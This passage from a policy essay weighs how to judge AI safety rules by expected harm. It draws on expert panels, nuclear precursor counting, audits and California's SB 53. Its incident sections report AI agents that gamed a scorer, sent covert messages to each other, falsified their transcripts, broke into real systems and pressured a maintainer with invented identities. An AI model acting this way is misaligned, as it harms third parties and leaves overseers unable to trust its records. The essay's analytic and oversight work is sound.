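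For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and tested this substitute on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When such estimates are multiplied together, two that are each 70% too low make the product too low by a factor of eleven. The human and simulated estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

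It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth. One human expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently after overlooking the baseline. The experts also varied in how well they recognized their own uncertainty. Those who disagree with everyone else should generally be less certain, but some of the outliers gave narrow ranges.

AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall was an artifact of the ranges they gave. When a loss is usually $1 million but occasionally $50 million, the rare cases pull the average well above $1 million. The simulated experts tended to give narrower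 and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the average even where they saw little change in the threat.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge all this and advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They describe their results as illustrations, not forecasts. The accuracy of their estimates also can't be checked against past data, because nobody can observe how much damage criminals would have done last year without AI.

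Their model can still help someone assess a rule, because it shows which number the rule is supposed to change. They assumed that determined attackers could get around developers' safeguards, and they suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gains full use of the AI model. If a rule lowered that probability from 80% to 60%, it would remove a quarter of the added harm. A critic who thinks attackers would use an unprotected AI model instead could enter 80% with and without the rule and find no benefit, and both sides would know that they disagree about this probability.

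*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies a similar approach to Claude Mythos Preview to work out which release conditions would keep the additional harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. The analysis treats the extra attacks as a fraction of existing ones, so the result depends heavily on how much damage cyberattacks already do, for which it tries $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. If AI added 0.5% to existing losses, the extra harm would be $500 million with the lowest figure, which is under the limit, and $5 billion with the highest, which is far over it.

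The comparison with the law is also loose, because the $1 billion in the Illinois and California definitions is the damage from a single incident. A thousand attacks that cost $2 million each would exceed the analysis's yearly limit, even though none of them would be catastrophic under those laws.

Another input, Mythos Preview's success rate, rose within months from three in ten attempts in an earlier evaluation to six in ten, the figure used in the analysis. An estimate therefore needs to include the date it was made.

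### Harms nobody has listed

An event tree can include only the accidents its designers think of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the central weakness of AI risk analysis. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who looks only at past losses ignores the other two groups.

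They use a standard insurance formula for the total loss over a period *t*:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Z*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>

*N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes, which occur randomly at some average rate, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes occur once in 50 years on average and cost $20 billion each, the expected loss is $400 million a year. But nobody can estimate *Z* without some idea of what might go wrong.

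Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. They would have the groups repeat the exercise regularly to reduce the number of catastrophes no one has imagined. They also argue that the groups should stay independent, which seems wise because people who have spent months on a scenario may come to think it likely.

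The precedent is American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had happened, but an insurer can estimate the loss by looking up which buildings it covers downwind. In the passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the government asks only for the size of the loss and not for its probability, which is the harder of the two to estimate for AI. The details make the loss easy to estimate, but they also make the exact scenario almost certain never to happen, so an underwriter would have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar attacks.

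A risk model that counts only listed harms misjudges some rules more than others. A requirement to screen orders for dangerous DNA helps against one known threat. A requirement to isolate risky tests or report incidents quickly might also help against threats that nobody has described, so a calculation based on listed scenarios will tend to undervalue it. Rules can also have unlisted costs, so the possibility of unlisted benefits doesn't by itself justify adopting a broad rule.

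### The record of expert panels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 international experts, while only nine worked on the ransomware scenario. A larger panel reduces the influence of any one person's mistake, but it can't correct a mistake that most of its members share.

Forecasts of AI progress seem to have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed that the AI Security Institute's forecasts of AI hacking ability were also too low.

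Both errors are in the same direction, which suggests that a legislature relying on such forecasts would have expected dangerous capabilities too late. The experts did not necessarily underestimate the probability of a catastrophe, because that also depends on how quickly defenders use the same tools, how many people want to cause mass harm, and what developers do to stop them. A sensible judge would raise an old estimate of capabilities and treat an estimate of the overall risk as more uncertain in both directions.

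A legislature may have had good reason to rely on these forecasts at the time, but one that consults the same panel in 2027 without any adjustment will have less excuse.

Simulated experts are cheaper than human panels, but they may not reduce the error. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies language models as substitutes for these panels and mentions earlier work in which the models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's ratings and had a positive bias. In Murray and colleagues' study, the simulated experts mostly gave lower figures than people did, so a judge can't apply the same correction to all simulated estimates.

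### Rules that make products less safe

A rule could make *p*<sub>1</sub> higher than *p*<sub>0</sub>, although the calculations so far have treated a useless rule, where the two are equal, as the worst case. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes one way this could happen.

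Their model has two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes, and can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so a large improvement by one company costs more than two small ones by both. In the simplest version, the profits are

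*U*<sub>G</sub> = δ*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

*U*<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where G is the generalist and D the specialist. The generalist brings safety to β<sub>0</sub> and the specialist raises it to β<sub>1</sub>. The generalist's share of the revenue is δ, *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> determine the costs.

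The table shows what happens under four sets of rules if the companies split the revenue equally and *r*, *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> all equal 1.

| Minimum safety required by law | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 from the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
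| 0.50 from the generalist, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25 to safety. If the law requires 0.49 from the specialist alone, the generalist can stop spending on safety. The specialist must then supply the full 0.49 itself, and it agrees because it still makes a tiny profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the law. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and a minimum near 0.375 reduces its safety by about a quarter.

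Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of the model, some weak minimum (one below the safety the product would have reached anyway) will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A stricter minimum of 0.60 improves safety even when it applies only to the specialist, but it leaves the specialist with no profit.

The last row has the best result, with both companies earning more than they would without a rule and the product twice as safe. They could have agreed to this themselves, but once the generalist had spent its money, the specialist would have profited by doing less than it promised. A law makes the specialist's promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

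The warning does not apply very directly to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they put their main duties on the developers of the most capable models. In a numerical example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a safety minimum for the generalist alone slightly improves the safety of all three products. Laufer points out in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The warning would be more relevant to a legislature that exempted large developers and regulated only the hospitals, banks and software companies that use their models.

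The model also assumes that safety brings in revenue. This is plausible for preventing errors in a medical summary, which would annoy the customer, but less so for preventing a model from helping a stranger make a weapon. If revenue did not depend on safety at all, neither company in the simple version would spend anything on safety without a rule, so a rule could not reduce that spending. Fear of lawsuits gives developers some reason to prevent catastrophes, so a rule could still reduce their safety spending, but perhaps by less than in the example.

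Rules could also backfire in other ways. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, would prefer an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and asks whether lighter rules would reduce the risk of extinction in the meantime. He considers both benefits and drawbacks, including the possibility that a legislature that has passed a light rule may feel it has dealt with the problem. His question is broader than the one in the two-company model because by "weak" he means light rules in general, which could still demand more than developers would do by themselves.

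An ex ante estimate should include these possibilities. Suppose a $200 million rule has an 80% chance of lowering the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss by 0.05 percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by 0.1 points. The expected reduction is 0.04 − 0.02, or 0.02 points, which is worth $200 million, so the rule breaks even. An estimate that ignored the chance of backfiring would put the benefit at $400 million, twice the rule's cost.

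### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The break-even threshold shrinks as the loss grows, and a critic may object that this lets people justify any rule. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A rule that costs $200 million would then break even if it lowered the yearly probability of extinction by one in 400 million, and nobody could show that a rule's effect is smaller than that. The swine flu advisers reasoned similarly when they left out the probability of a pandemic.

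The objection is sound for arguments of this kind, but few people who worry about extinction think the probability is that small. If a supporter of a rule claims that it lowers a 1% risk to 0.9%, her argument doesn't depend only on the size of the loss. Her critics should dispute the 1% or the 0.9%, and she should have evidence for both.

Evidence that a rule would reduce the risk is especially important. There must be a plausible mechanism that makes the rule more likely to do good than harm. A law that required developers to paint their data centers green could conceivably prevent extinction, but it could just as conceivably cause it. With no reason to think either is more likely, the law's expected effect is zero, however large the loss would be.

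Legislators also have to choose among precautions, because thousands of rules might pass a test of one in 400 million and no country could afford them all. Money spent on a rule with a speculative effect can't go to one with a well-supported effect, such as better monitoring for epidemics. Comparing rules by how much they reduce risk per dollar prevents the size of the loss from deciding the choice, since the same $80 quadrillion figure applies to every rule against extinction.

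Navaie has nearly the opposite worry, that good average performance can make people too relaxed by hiding the danger of rare losses vastly larger than ordinary ones. He wants the evidence behind a safety claim to be stronger when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. He does not want AI researchers to adopt aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, because aviation has accident statistics, well-understood failures and stable conditions that they lack.

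That is a reasonable demand of a developer who claims a model is safe, but it is less helpful to a legislature. Navaie adds that even seemingly negligible risks need a justification before anyone dismisses them. A legislature that applied this standard to every imaginable catastrophe would never finish, so it has to set some risks aside on thin evidence, as people do when they enter a house without inspecting the ceiling.

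A legislature can report the worst cases separately so that they aren't hidden in an average. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. Suppose there is a 0.9% chance each year of a $10 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1.09 billion a year, and 92% of it comes from the rarer event. A legislature that spends $200 million a year to halve both risks is therefore mostly paying to halve a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. If it says so when it adopts the rule, critics can dispute the estimated probability, the claim that the rule would halve it, or the cost without waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs.

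## Tests, audits and incident reports as evidence of a rule's effect

If someone claims that a rule halves a risk, researchers can check parts of that claim within months, long before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will occur. They can measure how well a required safeguard works, how many developers use it, and how often events occur that could have led to a catastrophe.

### The same model with and without a safeguard

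In the most direct test, researchers give an AI model the same dangerous task many times and switch the safeguard on in a random half of the runs. If the model does harm in 10% of runs without the safeguard and 2% with it, the rate of harm is 80% lower with the safeguard. The model and the task are the same in both halves, so only the safeguard or chance can explain the difference.

When harm is rare, researchers need many runs to rule out chance. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs, or 8%, in which an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. To detect the effect of a safeguard that stops 80% of such runs, researchers would need roughly 170 runs with it and 170 without it, and would still have a one-in-five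 chance of missing the effect.

AISI's own runs can't provide the comparison. The institute wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous behavior) in every run.

After incidents of its own, Anthropic simulated one that had involved its model Claude Mythos 5 and tested two newer models in the simulation. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that concerned the company. Because the models differ in many ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one precaution. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they might act differently if they believed the targets were real. Anthropic added that the filters in its commercial products would have provided a layer of defense that was missing in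 the incidents. That is plausible, and the company could measure the filters' effect by running the simulation again with them on.

A safeguard's score also depends on how researchers phrase the task. Levy and Perl cite a finding that trivial changes to a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Attackers will keep trying new wordings, so a useful test includes people assigned to defeat the safeguard.

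### From a safeguard to a rule

Suppose such tests show that a safeguard stops 80% of the harm. A rule requires it only for models that account for 60% of the exposure, meaning the use that could lead to a catastrophe, and developers comply for 90% of that. The total reduction is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432

or 43%. If developers would have achieved half of this reduction without the rule, the rule itself adds only about 22%.

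Both percentages refer to the risk in a world where nobody uses the safeguard. If that risk is 1% a year, voluntary precautions lower it to 0.784% and the rule lowers it further to 0.568%. The rule's baseline is 0.784%, because developers would take the voluntary precautions anyway, so the rule removes about 28% of its baseline risk. Whichever percentage its supporters quote, the rule lowers the risk by 0.216 percentage points a year, which reduces the expected loss from a $100 billion catastrophe by $216 million a year.

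Each number needs its own evidence. The 80% can come from experiments, the 60% from records of how people use AI models, and the 90% from audits. It is hardest to establish what developers would have done without the rule. An analyst could look at their precautions before the rule took effect, or at developers too small for the rule to cover, though small companies may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the rule.

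If each of the first three figures is ten percentage points too high, the reduction is 28% instead of 43%. The multiplication also assumes that developers who ignore the rule are no more dangerous than those who obey it. If the most careless developers are the least likely to comply, 90% compliance will cover less than 90% of the risk.

### Counting precursors at nuclear plants

A precursor is a recorded event that completes part of a sequence of events that could lead to a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has counted precursors to reactor accidents since 1979. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC started the program that summer, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, following a 1978 recommendation.

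The NRC looks for possible precursors in the plants' event reports and its own inspection reports. For an event such as a power cut, analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given everything that had already failed. If a component was broken for a while and nothing happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period. Either kind counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

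In the earlier example of a plant with two backup generators, suppose that outside power fails and one generator doesn't start. The other has a one-in-100 chance of failing, and if it does, the crew has a one-in-ten chance of not restoring power in time. The probability of core damage is one in 1,000, so the event would be a significant precursor even if the second generator started and nobody outside the plant noticed anything.

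In 2024, the plants filed 165 event reports. Analysts discarded 141 at the first screening and studied the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). They identified ten precursors, including one for which the plant had filed no report. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators that were faulty or failed a test, or faults in their supporting equipment.

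<br>

Precursors are useful evidence because they are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose that without a rule, ten precursors occur each year and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 1% a year. A rule that halves the number of precursors then halves the risk. If only ten precursors occur in the rule's first two years, that result is over 20 times more probable if the rule works than if it does nothing. With only the absence of catastrophes as evidence, it took 457 years to reach a ratio of 10.

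This works only if the rule prevents serious precursors as well as mild ones. American plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A rule that prevented half of the other 72 would nearly halve the count but reduce the risk by less than a fifth.

The NRC's threshold also varies from plant to plant for events such as power cuts. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 had a six-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage but did not count, whereas a power cut at South Texas with a four-in-a-million chance did. Adding up the events' probabilities avoids this problem, and the NRC publishes this total alongside its count.

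Neither the count nor the total showed a statistically significant trend over the decade. Hunter takes the lack of any increase as a sign that the agency's oversight remains effective. But the trend would look the same if the plants had been equally safe with less oversight, and there are no unregulated plants to compare them with. There were also too few precursors to detect a moderate increase. If 30 of the 74 had occurred in the first five years and 44 in the last five, a rise of nearly half, the difference would still not be significant in a simple test. Precursors involving failed diesel generators did become more common, and the 16 in the last three years tie the program's record.

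### The AI incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was a precursor in the same sense, because several barriers failed and a few held. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the problems were impossible, and the agents given those looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

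OpenAI's monitoring also failed. The company took at least a week after the first misbehavior to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

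AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

An NRC analyst would ask how likely that attempt was to end in disaster. Suppose a maintainer would approve such code one time in ten, approved code would reach critical systems one time in 50, and the damage there would be catastrophic one time in 100. The probability of a catastrophe would then be one in 50,000, or 20 times the NRC's threshold for a precursor. These figures are invented, and for now an AI precursor program would have to rely almost entirely on expert judgment to estimate the real ones. It could at least record which barriers failed and which one held.

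### Denominators

The table compares the three sets of incidents.

| | Agents or runs involved | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face** | About 700 agents | Tens of thousands | A few percent at most |
| **Anthropic, unauthorized access** | 6 runs | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| **AISI, unsanctioned actions online** | 10 runs | 122 | 8% |

Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, quotes Anthropic's total from the company's own review. AISI's rate is about 2,000 times as high as Anthropic's, but that difference doesn't show how much more dangerous AISI's tests were. AISI gave its agents open internet access and a hard challenge, and it counted attempts as well as successful intrusions. Anthropic's total covers a large archive of evaluations, and an agent with no route to the internet could hardly have attacked anyone.

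AISI's 8% is an average of very different rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs combined. The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. AISI could fairly report the same results as 19 actions, 10 runs, or essentially one sustained episode with a few related ones. A regulator comparing one year with the next must use the same unit for both.

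If we don't know the number of runs, an increase in incidents may reflect only an increase in use. If incidents double while runs triple, the rate per run falls by a third, which is a sign that precautions are working. The public still faces twice as many incidents, so a regulator should publish both the count and the rate.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has collected incidents from public reports, private reports by companies and its own tests (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR's May report includes 44 incidents. A collection like this can show that a kind of misbehavior exists and what it looks like, but not how often it happens.

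### More reports with fewer incidents

Over 300 cases of AI systems escaping control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully came to light in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government funds through AISI. The systems may have become worse, but OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their breaches in July, which gave people a reason to look for such behavior and report it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) proposes detecting AI scheming from public sources because laboratory tests may produce behavior that doesn't occur in ordinary use. That is a good reason to collect such reports, though their number will depend partly on how much people are talking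 about AI.

The AI Incident Database has a similar problem. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026) points out in *AI Incident Roundup* that some of them came from working through older news reports.

A successful rule could increase the number of reported incidents if it also leads developers to report a larger share of them. Suppose 100 incidents occur in a year and developers report 20 of them. A new law then cuts the number of incidents to 60 and raises the share reported to 60%. The regulator now receives 36 reports, an increase of 80%, even though incidents have fallen by 40%.

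Anthropic's review shows that incidents can go undetected for months. The company found its three incidents only when it searched in July, and the earliest dated from April. The affected organizations had not noticed them, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*.

A regulator can estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody found, by having two groups search the same records separately. Suppose the developer finds 30 incidents, an outside auditor finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The auditor found 12 of the developer's 30, or 40%, so its 20 incidents are probably about 40% of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 50. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The estimate is too low when some incidents are hard for anyone to find, which is likely if an agent has hidden what it did.

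The reports must also include the details an investigator needs to identify an incident's causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases do not systematically record these details. Both the OpenAI and AISI incidents involved agents with tasks that were impossible or seemed to be, though AISI says this does not fully explain what happened in its tests. A list that recorded only the damage would not show that connection, and a legislature could not tell from it whether a required safeguard would have helped.

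The NRC's program depends on plants reporting events that hurt nobody. Illinois exempts thefts of model weights that cause no injury, so the state will never receive reports of some of the most informative precursors. The count of precursors can also fall because a regulator is inspecting less. Serious inspection findings accounted for 69% of the NRC's precursors in the decade to 2016 and 51% in the decade to 2024. The NRC staff have since proposed changes to make inspections more efficient, partly in response to an order to reduce unnecessary burdens. If the count falls after those changes, the agency will need to show that the drop isn't due to inspectors missing more precursors.

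### What audits verify, and who pays

An audit can supply the compliance figure in the earlier calculation, but that figure doesn't show how well the safeguard works. If auditors find 90% of developers use a required safeguard, it could stop 80% of the harm or 8%. Auditors can also check the figures that other evidence depends on, such as the number of runs, and search a sample of records for incidents the developer missed.

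The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked out how to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some falsified material, all of it small in scale. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

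An auditor who depends on a developer for money has a reason to be lenient. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and the two METR employees and one contractor who investigated the Hugging Face incident took none from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also decided what they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that they had disclosed any important removals.

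The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they worried a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that refusing payment doesn't make an investigator independent if the company can refuse access next time.

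The investigation's agreed scope left out questions that matter for judging a rule. Redwood Research, whose employee worked on the investigation, notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. The investigators could not examine how OpenAI had handled these precursors, and they did not assess whether its planned remedies would work.

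METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. For the worst incidents, a law could let them do this without an invitation. Independent checks are also rare in AI safety research. In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing a check could be as high as 28%, which is still low.

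### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. A safety case could help a legislature because it has to state what the claim of safety depends on.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case early in the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. In the AI versions, the argument is mostly that a finished model is safe to release because its developer has tested it and found no serious problem. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely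 because the engines passed tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

Finding no problems is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses on average has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, yet it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. And the tests may miss the conditions that cause failures in ordinary use. Navaie argues that no set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might encounter, so instead of certificates he wants safety claims that outsiders can inspect and challenge.

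AISI's incident shows why safety cases should be kept up to date. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A safety case could have listed that judgment as an assumption to check whenever a more capable model arrived. AISI will now require its staff to justify internet access each time.

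### How a rule could fail

A critic may object that a rule judged by the evidence available at its adoption can never be shown to have failed, because its supporters will say it worked if no catastrophe occurs and blame bad luck if one does.

A rule can be faulted if the evidence for it was poor at adoption, as it was for the decision to vaccinate almost every American against swine flu. Later results can also count against a rule if lawmakers write down, when they adopt it, what they expect to observe, when they will check, and which results would show that the rule had failed.

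Levy and Perl propose that an authority certifying AI systems first publish an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. Testers would then estimate the system's failure rate, and anyone who repeated the test could confirm or overturn the certificate. The statistical tools Levy and Perl recommend measure ordinary errors, such as an automatic braking system misreading an image, and do not cover deliberate attacks. Lawmakers could still set the standard before the test.

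Meeting a safety target is useful evidence only if the agency would probably miss the target when safety got worse. The NRC (1999) had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. A later NRC report dates the last one to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. If significant precursors normally occur once in ten years, the agency would have a 96% chance of meeting its goal in any given year even if they became three times as common.

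Break-even analysis can supply better targets. Suppose the rule in the earlier calculation costs $200 million a year, slightly less than the $216 million of harm it is expected to prevent. The table shows how far off each assumption could be before the rule cost more than the harm it prevented, if the other assumptions held.

| | Expected at adoption | Rule no longer worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
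| Harm that the safeguard stops | 80% | Below 74% |
| Exposure that the rule covers | 60% | Below 56% |
| Compliance | 90% | Below 83% |
| Share of the reduction that would have happened anyway | 50% | Above 54% |

This rule has little room for error, and lawmakers who saw the table might look for a cheaper one. At $100 million a year, the safeguard would need to prevent only 37% of the harm to justify its cost. In either case, a critic could refute the case for the rule with an experiment or an audit, whether or not a catastrophe had occurred.

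Precursors can also be evidence against a rule. Suppose supporters of the rule meant to halve ten precursors a year had predicted ten in its first two years, and there were 20. That result would be about 48 times more probable if the rule did nothing than if it had halved precursors. To prevent arguments over whether better reporting raised the count, lawmakers could specify that it will come from a random sample of records, searched the same way each year.

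Supporters of a failing rule may say that AI models became more dangerous than anyone expected. They could be right, so lawmakers should plan to have testers repeat the original experiment on both the original model and new ones. If the safeguard still stops 80% of the harm with the original model but only 30% with the new ones, it has become obsolete. If it stops 30% with both, the first estimate was probably wrong.

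Agencies sometimes postpone reviews. The NRC suspended some of its self-assessments for 2024 and 2025 because a new law required it to do similar work. That reason was reasonable, but an agency could also find a reasonable explanation for postponing the review of a failing rule. A legislature could instead assign the review to an outside body, or have the rule expire unless legislators vote to renew it after reading the results.

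A rule that misses its targets should be fixed or repealed. Its authors are at fault if the record shows that they ignored better estimates, or if they set no targets, so that nobody could tell whether the rule was working.

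## California's SB 53 judged by the evidence of September 2025

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The legislature's committee papers, the expert report behind the bill, and arguments for and against it are public, so anyone can try to judge the law by the evidence available at the time. They would need to find in that record what the baseline risk was, how and by how much the law would lower it, what the law would cost, and what would show that its supporters were wrong.

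### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table follows the summary of the final text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

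| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must include their risk assessments |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | All frontier developers |
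| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Do not punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation | All frontier developers |

SB 53 sets the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as Illinois does, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Its definition excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share prices, however large.

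Under SB 53, each large developer decides what to promise in its framework. It must explain how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators, but the law does not specify an acceptable level of risk. A developer can therefore comply easily by promising little, though it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the promises it makes.

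### How the bill reached its final form

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire auditors, take reasonable measures against critical harm and be able to shut a dangerous model down. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on one, and it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

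Until July 2025, SB 53 was a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0. Senator Wiener added the transparency rules that month (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The bill was last amended on September 5. Six days later, an Assembly committee heard two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). On September 13, eight days after the last amendments, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8, in the only vote the full Senate took on the transparency rules (LegiScan's *CA SB53*, 2025).

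To satisfy opponents, legislators used those amendments to drop independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made thefts of model weights and losses of control reportable only if someone dies or is injured. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

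### The baseline risk

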